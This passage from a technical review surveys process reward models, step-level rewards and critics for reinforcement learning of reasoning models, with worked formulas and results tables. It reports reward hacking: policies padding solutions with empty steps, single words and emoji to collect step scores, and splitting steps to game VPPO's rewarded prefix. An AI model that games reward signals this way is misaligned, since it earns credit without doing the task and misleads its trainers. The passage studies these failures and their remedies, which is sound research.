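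### Solutions that backtrack

Lightman and colleagues worked with solutions that mostly went straight from the problem to an answer, but reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero write thousands of tokens, check their results and abandon approaches. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) classifies the steps in such solutions. A "verify" step double-checks a result without leaving the current path, while a "backtrack" step rejects the path and returns to an earlier point. Other steps propose an idea, often starting with "perhaps" or "what if".

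Proposals are hard to label correct or incorrect, because a solver can try an approach and find that it fails without stating anything false. Once a solution contains a real error, it is also unclear how to label later steps, since a step can follow validly from a false premise and still be useless. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) therefore labels prefixes, meaning everything written so far, by whether they contain an error. This is precise, but in the multiplication example it marks every prefix from the second line on as faulty, including the complete solution with the right answer. Training sets that stop at the first error avoid this problem by leaving out the correction.

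Sampled continuations have the opposite weakness. As a model gets better at noticing its mistakes, it recovers from wrong steps more often, so more of those steps are labeled correct. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) proposes using a language model to check whether each successful continuation explicitly revises the step in question. Those that do are counted as failures for that step. If six of eight continuations from the false multiplication reach 1,680, all by redoing the multiplication, the step's label falls from 6/8 to 0. The method depends on the language model spotting the revision, and it doesn't raise the labels of correct steps from which the completer can't reach the answer.

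Longer solutions also take many more tokens to label by sampling. If a 10,000-token solution has 200 steps, sampling eight completions from each step, at an average of 5,000 tokens per completion, takes 8 million tokens.

Newer models and tests address parts of this. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) presents PRMs for mathematical solutions in which the model reflects on its earlier steps. DeltaBench, introduced in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), tests PRMs and prompted language models on long solutions by QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and similar models in mathematics, programming and general reasoning. *Socratic-PRMBench* (2025) groups 2,995 test cases by type of reasoning. It found that PRMs detect errors much better in some types than in others, and often flag them several steps late. A late flag puts the blame on the wrong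 step, though this would do little harm when choosing among finished solutions.

### Writing a critique before scoring

An ordinary PRM judges each step in a single pass and can't redo a calculation. A generative PRM writes a critique of the step before giving its verdict (*A Survey of Process Reward Models*, 2025). In *Process Reward Models That Think* (2025), the critic goes through the solution in order, comments on each step, marks it correct or incorrect, and stops at the first error. *ScalePRM* (2025) trains one model that gives only verdicts and another that also explains them. Both learn from about 63,000 checks that a language model wrote without seeing the right answers. In some versions, the language model checked each solution 16 times, and the researchers used the agreement between these checks to choose which one to keep.

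Results on ProcessBench provide some evidence that reasoning before the verdict helps. Zhang and colleagues tested several general language models as critics. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model, reached an F1 of 71.5, while Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, more than twice its size but not a reasoning model, reached 61.2. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 87.9 without special training for the task, well above the 78.3 of the Qwen team's best PRM. These models also differ in other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive. Liu and colleagues report from direct comparisons that generative reward models typically do better than score-only ones built on the same base model, at least when choosing among solutions. Generative models are slower because they write text for every solution they judge.

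A critique is also reasoning, so it can be wrong. QwQ-32B-Preview found many errors in solutions to the olympiad problems in ProcessBench, but it also rejected 45% of the flawless solutions. A critic that stops at the first error would still reject the solution to 48 × 35 at its second line, before reaching the correction.

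## Using step scores as training rewards

When a PRM only chooses among finished solutions, the model that wrote them never learns which text scores well. Training on the PRM's scores does teach the policy this, because every update makes high-scoring solutions more probable. The policy writes hundreds of thousands of solutions during training, so if the PRM scores some kind of text too highly, the policy will sooner or later write some of it, and the next update will make it more common.

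The effect of using step scores as rewards depends heavily on how the trainer combines them. Reinforcement learning normally adds up the rewards in a rollout. Suppose one solution has 5 steps that the PRM scores at 0.9 each, and another has 20 steps scored at 0.6 each. The first gets a total reward of 4.5 and the second gets 12, even though each of its steps is worse. As long as scores are positive, an extra step always raises the total, whatever it contains. For much the same reason, the agent playing CoastRunners kept circling a lagoon to collect points instead of finishing the race.

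### Steps that do nothing

Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, showed how quickly a model can exploit this. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct on mathematics problems with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which normally uses a critic. A correct final answer was worth 5 points, and each step also received a score between 0 and 1 from a PRM trained using sampled continuations.

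Before this training, the model solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems. Training on right answers alone raised that to 30.6%. With the step scores added, accuracy fell to 11.2% after a single pass through the data.

In one example of this failure, the problem asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35 and so on. The solution opens with steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve", but does none of these things. The PRM gave each of the first five steps between 0.93 and 0.98, for a total of 4.78, nearly the value of a right answer. Later steps shrink to single words and emoji. A step consisting of the word "nothing" got a low score of 0.13, but that was still more than stopping would have earned. The whole solution collected 146.42 points.

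Two obvious ways to discourage padding are to divide the total reward by the number of steps and to subtract a fixed penalty for each step. Gao and colleagues tested both by adding padding to a correct solution. When the last sentence was repeated enough times, the padded solution still scored higher than the original under both methods. Averaging fails whenever the padding scores higher than the real steps. For example, adding five empty steps that score 0.95 each to five real steps that score 0.6 each raises the average from 0.6 to 0.775.

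### Clip and Delta

Gao and colleagues then proposed two remedies of their own. Clip subtracts a threshold η from each score s and cuts off anything above zero:

r = min(s − η, 0)

With η = 0.7, a step scored 0.9 gets a reward of 0 and a step scored 0.6 gets −0.1. The 5-step solution now totals 0 and the 20-step solution totals −2. Padding can no longer raise the total, although a model can still avoid penalties by writing fewer steps that score below 0.7.

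Delta subtracts the next step's score from the current one. For a solution with K steps,

rₖ = sₖ − sₖ₊₁ for k < K − 1, with r_{K−1} = s_{K−1} and r_K = 0

The last step earns nothing from the PRM because the checker already judges the final answer. This looks backwards, since a step earns more if the next one is worse. But the training algorithm credits a step with all the rewards from that point on, and in that sum the later scores cancel:

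| Step | PRM score | Delta reward | Sum of rewards from here on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 (answer) | any | 0 | 0 |

Each step ends up with its own score plus the reward for the final answer, so adding more steps no longer raises what the first step receives. However, an empty announcement scored 0.98 still gets more credit than a real calculation scored 0.80 if a right answer is equally likely after either. Clip removes that difference when its threshold is below 0.80, which is a reason to use the two methods together.

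These are the results for the 1.5-billion-parameter model on MATH, with the model always choosing its most probable next token:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.90 |
| Right answers only | 30.58 |
| Plus an outcome reward model | 30.57 |
| Plus step scores | 11.16 (after pass 1 of 5) |
| Plus standardised step scores | 29.66 (pass 2), 12.36 (pass 5) |
| Plus step scores with Clip | 30.30 |
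| Plus step scores with Delta | 30.68 |
| Plus step scores with both | 31.44 |

The outcome reward model made no difference, probably because it only estimates what the checker already determines exactly. Clip and Delta clearly prevented the collapse, but it is less clear that they made the step scores useful, since the best version beat rewarding correct answers alone by 0.86 points, or 43 of the 5,000 test problems.

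The same comparison on five more models, up to 7 billion parameters, gave similar results. Across all six models, using both remedies raised the average score by about 0.4 points over rewarding right answers alone when the models chose their most probable tokens, and by 1.2 points when they sampled at random. The pass@16 scores of the 7-billion-parameter models hardly changed. The step scores seem to have made the models more consistent without letting them solve many new problems.

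### The weakest step, or a weighted average

Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, argue that adding up the scores is the main cause of the trouble. Their method, PURE, values a step by the lowest score from that point on:

value at step k = min(sₖ, sₖ₊₁, …, sₙ)

The 5-step solution is now worth 0.9 and the 20-step solution 0.6, and an extra step can only lower the minimum or leave it alone. This suits a chain of inferences, in which one false link ruins the conclusion however good the others are. To use it in ordinary training software, which adds rewards, PURE first rescales each score:

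rᵢ = sᵢ · exp(−sᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−sⱼ/T)

When T is small, the lowest score gets nearly all the weight. With T = 0.1, scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 give rewards of 0.002, 0.005 and 0.297, which add up to about 0.30.

In experiments on three base models, training with summed step scores collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum step score reached about the same accuracy as training on checked answers, in 30% as many updates. The best model, built on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, also used checked answers for a tenth of the problems. It scored 82.5% on the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) problems and averaged 53.3% over five benchmarks.

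Using the minimum step score as the reward doesn't correct the PRM's mistakes. It may also encourage a model to skip or merge steps, because a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Checking a few answers helps because an empty solution that the PRM rates highly then loses reward.

Li, Wang and colleagues argue in *Step-GRPO* that using the minimum step score can give too much importance to a detour. They take a weighted average of the scores, with more weight on early and high-scoring steps, and divide it by ln(n + e) for a solution with n steps. If every step scores 0.9 in the 5-step solution and 0.6 in the 20-step solution, the first earns 0.9/ln(7.72) = 0.44 and the second earns 0.6/ln(22.72) = 0.19. The division discourages padding, but because each solution gets a single reward, every token gets the same advantage and the step scores no longer help to locate an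 error.

Their best model started from a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1. Its AIME 2024 accuracy rose from 28.7% to 36.7%, a gain of two to three problems out of 30, while its solutions shrank from about 11,800 tokens to 2,800. The control run on the same model used no step scores, but its reward wasn't binary either. Right answers earned between 0.5 and 1 and wrong ones between −1 and −0.5, depending on length. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of step scores from the effects of different length incentives.

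### Bonuses that cancel

All these formulas limit what padding can earn, but they still change the training objective. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999), Ng, Harada and Russell worked out which bonuses leave the objective unchanged. Reinforcement learning already had examples of padding by then. One program learning to ride a bicycle to a goal rode in circles, because it earned points for moving towards the goal and lost none for moving away.

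Take any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, which for a language model means the problem and the text so far. They called this function the potential. For a move from state s to state s′, add the bonus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The theorem says that a policy that is best with these bonuses is also best without them, and the reverse. It holds for any potential, including a badly wrong one. For any bonus that can't be written this way, there is some task in which adding it makes a worse policy come out on top.

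The proof of the first part is the same cancellation as in the Go example. Over a rollout with T moves, it leaves

Σₜ γᵗ · [γΦ(sₜ₊₁) − Φ(sₜ)] = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

If the designer sets the potential of a finished solution to zero, the bonuses add up to −Φ(s₀) for every solution to a given problem, so they can't change how the solutions rank by total reward.

For example, let γ = 1 and use the latest PRM score as the potential. Suppose the score is 0.5 before the solution starts, then 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9 after each of three steps. The bonuses are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.5, followed by −0.9 when the solution ends, for a total of −0.5. Ten padding steps that leave the score at 0.9 would not change this total. Without the final −0.9, which is easy to overlook, the solution would keep a reward for text that merely looks good at the end.

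| Step reward | PRM's total for a whole solution | Leaves the best policy unchanged? |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of scores | s₁ + … + sₙ | No, padding pays |
| Clip | Sum of shortfalls below η | No, avoiding doubtful steps pays |
| Minimum | The lowest score | No, avoiding doubtful steps pays |
| Delta | s₁ | No, each step keeps its own score as credit |
| Rise in score, repaid at the end | −Φ(s₀) | Yes |

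The guarantee also limits how much the bonuses can help. With γ = 1, the bonuses from step k to the end add up to −Φ(sₖ₋₁), whatever the model writes at step k. If the trainer credits the step with everything that follows, as GRPO does, the bonuses act only as a baseline. They can reduce noise, but they provide no information about the step that the final result wouldn't provide on average.

To learn more from a single solution, the trainer has to keep the step bonuses from fully canceling. It can use the estimate as a critic, crediting each step with the immediate change in the estimate and relying on the estimate for everything after that step. Alternatively, it can let each step keep its own bonus, but then it loses the guarantee.

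### Progress as another solver would measure it

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) chose the second way in *Rewarding Progress*. They reward a step for how much it raises the chance of reaching a right answer. That chance depends on who finishes the solution, and the obvious choice is the policy itself. But this adds nothing. If Q is the policy's chance of success after the step, V is its chance before the step, and α is the weight of the bonus, the total credit is

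Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

V doesn't depend on the step chosen, so it is only a baseline. The average update is larger than with outcome rewards alone but points in the same direction.

The second solver, called the prover, must therefore differ from the policy. Suppose the policy almost never solves a problem from either of two openings, so its own results show no difference between them. If a prover succeeds 50% of the time after one opening and 5% after the other, its progress scores favour the first, and the policy begins to explore there. The prover does not need to be stronger than the policy overall. A prover that always solves the problem is as useless as one that never does, because its success rate is the same after every opening.

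Setlur and colleagues trained models to predict this progress and used the predictions, together with the outcome, to train policies of 2 and 9 billion parameters. Accuracy was more than 6% higher than with outcome reward models, and training needed five to six times fewer samples. These gains are much larger than those from Clip and Delta. But the baselines used learned outcome models, so the results are weaker evidence of how the method would compare with a well-tuned GRPO run that uses an exact checker.

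The prover can also give high scores to steps that don't help the policy. For example, a prover that is good at coordinate geometry will score a coordinate set-up highly even if the policy can't complete the solution from there. The outcome part of the reward trains the policy out of using the set-up, but only after enough failed attempts.

### Token rewards from right and wrong answers

A fixed PRM becomes less reliable as the policy's solutions diverge from those the PRM was trained on. *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents PRIME, a method that keeps updating the reward model during training, using the checker's verdicts and no step labels.

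The reward model is itself a language model, φ, which starts as a copy of a fixed reference model. The reward for a token yₜ compares the probabilities that the two assign to it:

rₜ = β · log [p_φ(yₜ | text so far) / p_ref(yₜ | text so far)]

With β = 0.05, a token gets a reward of 0.035 if φ gives it twice the probability that the reference model does, and zero if both give it the same probability. The token rewards for a whole solution add up to β times the logarithm of the solution's probability under φ divided by its probability under the reference model. The trainer adjusts φ to make this total high for correct solutions and low for incorrect ones. Each token's reward is the amount it adds to the running total, so no further training is needed to get the token rewards.

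One training round goes as follows:

1. The policy writes several solutions to each problem, and the checker marks them right or wrong.
2. The trainer updates φ to predict these marks.
3. The updated φ assigns a reward to every token.
4. The trainer combines the token rewards with the outcome rewards and updates the policy.

If the policy learns to add padding that φ overrates, and the padding leads to wrong answers, the checker marks those solutions wrong and the next update of φ lowers their score. A fixed PRM would keep rewarding them. Because φ is trained only on the checker's marks, this correction doesn't work when the padded solutions still reach the right answer.

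A 7-billion-parameter model trained this way reached the training reward of a run with outcome rewards alone in 40% as many updates, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher. The full training, which started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Base, raised average benchmark scores by 15.1% over the same model after supervised training on worked solutions. That 15.1% gain includes everything reinforcement learning contributed, so only the comparison with outcome rewards alone measures the value of the token rewards.

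Results from other projects suggest that ordinary outcome training can do as well. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, PRIME's 7-billion-parameter model averages 43.0% over six mathematics benchmarks, while SimpleRL-Zoo, a model of the same size trained with rule-based rewards and no step scores, averages 44.7%. The two projects used different training data and settings, so this doesn't show that PRIME's token rewards were useless, but their advantage was too small to outweigh those differences.

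### Penalising only from the first error

In *Save the Good Prefix*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduce Verifiable Prefix Policy Optimization (VPPO), which uses a PRM only to locate the first error in a failed solution. They point out that tests such as ProcessBench measure this ability, while trainers have mostly used PRMs' raw scores, whose exact values have no clear meaning.

They first measured how much of each failed solution was correct. Among 3,000 randomly chosen failures from the training of Qwen3-4B-Base, 88% contained at least one correct step before the first error. On average, this correct opening made up 34% of the steps. To find the first error, they used the Qwen team's 7-billion-parameter PRM and took the first step that scored below 0.8. On a sample of 300 solutions, OpenAI's o1 model placed the first error at the same step 60% of the time. When the two models disagreed,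 the PRM usually flagged an earlier step, so the correct openings may average more than 34% of the steps.

One correct step may be little progress, however. In an example from the same project, the first step only restates the two functions given in the problem. Showing that the openings lead to solutions would be stronger evidence that they are useful. Liu and colleagues tested this on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. On 8 of them, the model failed in all 32 full attempts but succeeded at least once when it restarted from the correct opening of a failed attempt.

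But restarting also gave the model up to 1,024 attempts instead of 32, since it could try 32 continuations from each of up to 32 openings. A model that solves a problem 0.3% of the time has a 9% chance of at least one success in 32 attempts and a 95% chance in 1,024. The test therefore doesn't show how much the openings themselves helped.

VPPO uses the location of the error to set rewards. A correct solution earns 1 at its end, while a wrong one earns α = 0.5 at the end of its correct opening and nothing afterwards. Each token receives the total reward from that point on, so every token of a correct solution gets 1, tokens in the correct opening of a wrong solution get 0.5, and the rest get 0. The trainer then subtracts the group's mean, computed from each solution's token average, without dividing by the standard deviation.

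Suppose a group has eight solutions, and the rewarded opening covers 30% of each wrong one. The advantages are then:

| Right solutions in the group | Right solution | Opening of a wrong one | Rest of a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | +0.35 | −0.15 |
| 1 | +0.74 | +0.24 | −0.26 |
| 3 | +0.53 | +0.03 | −0.47 |
| 5 | +0.32 | −0.18 | −0.68 |

With step scores, a group with no right answer still produces an update, which it wouldn't with a binary reward. The last row shows that correct openings can still lose probability when most of the group succeeds. Liu and colleagues replaced the negative values that cause this with zero for Qwen3-4B, which was already post-trained. The two base models were more accurate without this change.

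The first version of VPPO led to a new kind of padding. The model labels its own steps "Step 1", "Step 2" and so on, and the PRM scores each labeled step as a whole. By splitting a long faulty step into short ones, the model could move its correct parts into the rewarded opening. One solution used 26 steps on a problem that another version of the model solved in four. The revised method shortens the rewarded opening, cutting as many tokens from its end as the problem statement contains. This reduced the number of steps and raised average accuracy from 34.4% to 35.4%.

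VPPO also changes the aim of training, because it can give a higher average reward to an approach that solves fewer problems. For example, one approach might solve a problem 40% of the time and always begin correctly, while another solves it 60% of the time but otherwise goes wrong in the first step. With α = 0.5, the first earns 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7 on average, and the second earns 0.6. A smaller α reduces this bias. In the experiments, values of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 worked about equally well, while 0.9 lowered average accuracy to 33.0%, below GRPO.

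### How much VPPO gains

Liu and colleagues trained three models on MATH problems and tested them on eight benchmarks, with 16 attempts per question. They also tried an older reward that weights the average step score at 80% and a right answer at 20%. Under that rule, a wrong solution with an average step score of 0.9 earns 0.72, more than the 0.68 earned by a right solution with an average of 0.6.

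| Average accuracy | Qwen3-4B-Base | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 33.7 | 36.6 | 42.9 |
| GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 34.0 | 37.0 | 43.3 |
| Average step score mixed with outcome | 31.8 | 35.2 | 39.8 |
| VPPO | 35.4 | 38.0 | 44.8 |

The mixture did worse than GRPO on all three models, and VPPO did better. The fairest comparison for VPPO is with the second row, which also doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and there VPPO leads by 1.0 to 1.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model, about three-quarters of that lead comes from a single contest, the February 2025 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament, where VPPO's accuracy was 12.9% against 6.7%. The averages are reported without a measure of variation between repeated training runs, so a one-point difference is only modest evidence.

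The results with many attempts are more encouraging. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems, VPPO raised pass@128 over ordinary GRPO by 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points for the three models. These gains fit VPPO's design, which protects the openings of approaches that haven't yet worked. By contrast, the pass-rate reward on code slightly lowered pass@16.

A theorem in the same paper suggests why the advantage could grow on harder problems. If a solution is a sequence of H choices between two options, and only one sequence leads to the answer, a model that starts by guessing finds a ten-step solution once in 1,024 attempts. With a PRM that identifies the first wrong step in each attempt, the model can learn the steps one after another, and the number of attempts needed grows roughly in proportion to H instead of doubling with each step. This assumes a perfect PRM. A pretrained model also doesn't start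 by guessing at every step, so the real advantage should be much smaller.

Methods other than step rewards can also get a signal from groups in which every attempt fails. Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, trained small models on puzzle questions, half of which have no answer and should get the response "Unknown". On the algebra version, GRPO taught all three models to say "Unknown" every time, which is right half the time. Their method, ANCHOR, adds one known correct solution to each group. With five failed attempts, the correct solution gets an advantage of +2.24 and each failure gets −0.45. A model with 1.7 billion parameters reached 99.3% with ANCHOR and 97.1% with training on easier puzzles first. ANCHOR needs complete correct solutions, which are easy to generate for artificial puzzles but scarce for hard mathematics.

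### Small models and short runs

The studies that report gains differ in their baselines and in what they count as a gain:

| Study | Largest model trained | Compared with | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 7 billion parameters | PPO on right answers | About 0.4 points with most probable tokens, 1.2 with sampling |
| PURE | 7 billion | Checked answers | Similar accuracy in 30% of the updates |
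| Setlur and colleagues | 9 billion | Outcome reward models | Over 6% in accuracy, 5 to 6 times fewer samples |
| PRIME | 7 billion | Outcome rewards only | Same training reward in 40% of the updates |
| VPPO | 8 billion | GRPO without dividing by the standard deviation | 1.0 to 1.5 points |
| Step-GRPO | 1.5 billion | Outcome reward scaled by length | Higher accuracy and shorter solutions |

The gains in speed are larger and more consistent than the gains in final accuracy. The experiments with the pass-rate reward showed that an early lead may not last, and most of the step-reward runs were short. VPPO's longest run took 768 processor-hours and the runs of Gao and colleagues on 7-billion-parameter models took about 1,280, while the longest run by Khatri and colleagues took 100,000. Without runs of that length, we cannot tell whether step rewards raise the accuracy that training eventually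 reaches or only help it reach the same accuracy sooner.

VPPO and Step-GRPO also trained on short solutions, with limits of about 4,000 tokens, compared with 65,536 in the later part of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. Long solutions contain more proposals, checks and corrected mistakes, which are hard for a PRM to judge. VPPO avoids part of this problem because it doesn't penalise errors that the model corrected on the way to a right answer. In a failed solution, though, it would still penalise everything after the first error, including the correction.

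The PRM must also be accurate enough to score the policy's steps. VPPO's PRM was about as large as the models it supervised, and at that size it added only roughly 10% to the time per update. For a policy with hundreds of billions of parameters, a comparable PRM would take a lot of compute to run and would probably be hard to train, because it would have to make fewer errors than a much stronger solver. None of these studies tested step rewards at that scale against an equally well-tuned binary baseline.

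## Learned and sampled value estimates for reasoning text

A critic also assigns a number to unfinished text, an estimate of its chance of success. The trainer uses this estimate only to divide credit for the final result among the tokens, not as a reward. PPO, the usual algorithm for training language models before GRPO, relies on such a critic.

### From partial text to credit for tokens

The critic is usually a second language model about as large as the policy. The trainer copies the policy or a reward model and swaps the layer that predicts the next token for one that outputs a single number. A training round then has four steps:

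1. The policy writes solutions, and the checker gives each one a result R of 0 or 1.
2. The critic reads each solution and produces an estimate V(sₜ) before every token.
3. The trainer combines these estimates with R to give each token its own advantage, and updates the policy.
4. The trainer adjusts the critic to reduce the squared error (V(sₜ) − R)² at every token.

In the last step, the target is 1 at every position in a correct solution and 0 at every position in a wrong one. If many solutions shared the same opening, the estimate with the smallest error would be the fraction of them that succeeded, which is the opening's value. But two long solutions rarely share more than their first few words, so the critic has to generalise from similar text.

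The third step uses generalized advantage estimation (GAE). It starts from the change in the estimate at each token,

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

Reasoning trainers usually set the discount factor γ to 1, and the reward rₜ is zero except at the last token, where it equals R. GAE then adds up the changes from the current token to the end, giving later ones less weight:

Âₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

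The trainer chooses λ between 0 and 1. The lost three-move game from the discussion of Go, with estimates of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.20, shows the effect:

| Move | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.05 | −0.175 | −0.50 |
| 2 | −0.35 | −0.45 | −0.55 |
| 3 | −0.20 | −0.20 | −0.20 |

The credit for each move is the change in the value estimate when λ = 0, and the result minus the estimate before the move when λ = 1.

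Rearranging the sum, as *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) does, shows how much of each advantage comes from the checker and how much from the critic. For a token k places before the end, with γ = 1,

Âₜ = λᵏR − V(sₜ) + (1 − λ) · [V(sₜ₊₁) + λV(sₜ₊₂) + λ²V(sₜ₊₃) + …]

Many PPO implementations use λ = 0.95 by default. For a token 100 positions before the end, the final reward then has a direct weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. The other 99.4% falls on the critic's later estimates, about half of it on the next 14 tokens. If the critic is accurate, this removes a lot of noise, because the advantage depends much less on luck in the rest of the solution. But if the critic overestimates the value of some kind of text, the policy learns to write it.

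With λ = 1, the critic's estimates for later tokens cancel, so each token's advantage is the full reward minus the baseline V(sₜ). Errors in this baseline, however large, don't change the average update, but they can make the updates noisier.

### DeepSeek's case against the critic

DeepSeek compared PPO and GRPO in the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in 2025. It used each algorithm to train DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite, which has 16 billion parameters and uses 2.4 billion for each token, on MATH. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but came close at λ = 1, where the advantages don't depend on later value estimates. This suggests that the critic's estimates caused the gap, though the comparison covers only one small model on one task.

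DeepSeek's practical objection is that running the critic and tuning λ take extra resources. The critic and its optimizer need 112 GB of memory for a 7-billion-parameter model, according to *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025). If careful tuning only makes PPO perform as well as GRPO, then GRPO is the sensible choice because it is simpler.

DeepSeek also argues that values are inherently hard to predict in long reasoning. The critic has to forecast the final result from the beginning of a solution, but a reasoning model often checks and revises what it wrote, so the beginning may be a poor predictor of that result.

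Revision doesn't make the value undefined. In the multiplication example, the chance of success after the false line was 0.70, precisely because the solver often caught the error. But revision does limit how useful even a perfect critic can be. If p is the overall success rate, the variance of the result splits into two parts:

p(1 − p) = Var(V) + E[V(1 − V)]

The first part is the variance that the text so far can explain, and the second comes from randomness in the rest of the solution. Suppose p = 0.5 and, halfway through, half of the solutions have a 0.9 chance of success and the rest have a 0.1 chance. Var(V) is then 0.16 out of a total variance of 0.25, so an exact value would remove 64% of the variance. If the model corrects most of its mistakes, the chances might be 0.6 and 0.4, and an exact value would remove only 4%.

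This supports DeepSeek's decision to save resources by omitting the critic, but it can't by itself explain PPO's poor result at λ = 0.95. A critic that correctly put every unfinished solution near 0.5 would do no harm at any λ, because the harm comes from wrong estimates.

### How wrong the estimates are

Kazemnejad and colleagues took partial solutions from PPO training, had the policy complete each one 256 times, and treated the share of correct answers as its true value. Their largest model was DeepSeekMath 7B, trained on MATH.

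The critic often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded and low values to ones that nearly always did. Only about 65% of its estimates ever came within 0.05 of the true value. It still scored well on explained variance, a standard measure of how much of the variation in results the estimates account for, with values between 0.7 and 0.9 across the tasks. The researchers also sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest estimate to the best one. For most of training, it did little better than picking at random.

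These results are compatible if the critic mainly learns which problems the policy usually solves. Such a critic can predict many results correctly without distinguishing better steps from worse ones. The group mean in GRPO already estimates how often the policy solves a problem, without a second network.

The critic's errors also grew towards the end of a solution, even though the result should be easier to predict there. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that the critic had memorised the openings of solutions, which are similar across attempts, and couldn't generalise to the more varied later steps.

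In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found similar errors in a newer model. They checked only whether the critic's estimate moved in the right direction from one checkpoint to the next in each solution. The critic was right 50.3% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.9% at the last. In one solution, the policy correctly wrote that sin²x = 0 and then claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. This mistake lowered the true chance of success by 0.99, but the critic's estimate rose by 0.04.

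Many steps barely change the chance of success, so the direction of the change is often close to arbitrary, and a score near 50% makes the critic look worse than it is. Even so, a critic that can't distinguish a fatal mistake from progress isn't usefully assigning credit to steps.

### Completing the solution several times

VinePPO replaces the critic with sampling. At the end of each reasoning step, the trainer gives the text so far back to the policy, which completes it K times. The share of right answers is the estimate,

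V̂(sₜ) = (1/K) · Σₖ Rₖ

and every token in a step gets the change in this estimate from the start of the step to its end. This is credit of the λ = 0 kind, which would be dangerous with a faulty critic. Here it is safe on average, because the estimates are unbiased for any K. Math-Shepherd labels steps with the same kind of sampling, but it uses the labels to train a reward model. VinePPO uses them only to divide credit for the checker's verdict, and they always describe the current policy.

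The estimates are noisy, though. With K = 9 and an even chance of success, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/9), or about 0.17. The difference between two such estimates has a standard error of 0.24, so a step that raises the chance of success by 0.1 will often appear to lower it. An error of 0.24 is still less than half the standard deviation of a single result, which is 0.5.

In practice, the estimates were more accurate than this suggests, with between 70% and 90% of them within 0.05 of the true value. An estimate from nine completions can't be that close when the true value is 0.5, because the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. Most of the partial solutions must therefore have been nearly certain to succeed or to fail. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps don't change the chance of success much. Credit for single steps should help most when, as here, a few steps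 decide the result.

VinePPO beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on both MATH and GSM8K, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, and the gap was wider on MATH. The PPO baseline was well tuned, and the researchers chose λ = 1 after trying values from 0.95 to 1. Each VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update with the smaller model and up to twice as long with the larger one, but VinePPO needed far fewer updates. It reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with the smaller model and two-thirds of the time with the larger one.

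The comparison with GRPO is less conclusive. All methods trained on 64 solutions per problem, but VinePPO also generated completions that didn't count towards this total. A ten-step solution needs about 90 of these completions. GRPO could have used the same extra computation for larger groups or longer training, and the reported timings compare VinePPO only with PPO.

The solutions were also short, limited to 1,024 tokens. Sampling from every step of a long solution to estimate values takes as much compute as doing so to label steps. Long solutions also contain far more checking and revision, and nobody has shown that the same gains hold for them.

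### Trees and segments

A tree of solutions needs less text than separate solutions, because branches share their beginnings. If the policy writes the first quarter of a solution once, then continues in two different ways after each of the first three quarters, it produces eight complete solutions by writing 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 quarters. Eight separate solutions would take 32. The estimated value at any fork is the share of right answers among the solutions that pass through it, and the trainer can learn from all eight solutions.

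Sharing text between solutions makes the estimates less accurate and the solutions less varied. The estimate after the first quarter rests on eight results, but each estimate after the second quarter rests on four, and each one after the third on only two. All eight solutions also share the same first quarter, so an error there may make them all fail. Wang and colleagues mention TreeRL and TreePO as methods in this family and object that such methods still need extra sampling or search during training.

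Dividing the text into segments can also help a learned critic. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes SAE as using the critic's estimates only at the boundaries between segments. In a 5,000-token solution with λ = 0.95 applied at every token, practically none of the final reward reaches the first token directly. If λ is instead applied once per 100-token segment, there are only 49 boundaries between the first segment and the last, and about 8% of the reward reaches the first segment.

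### Keeping the critic with a better λ

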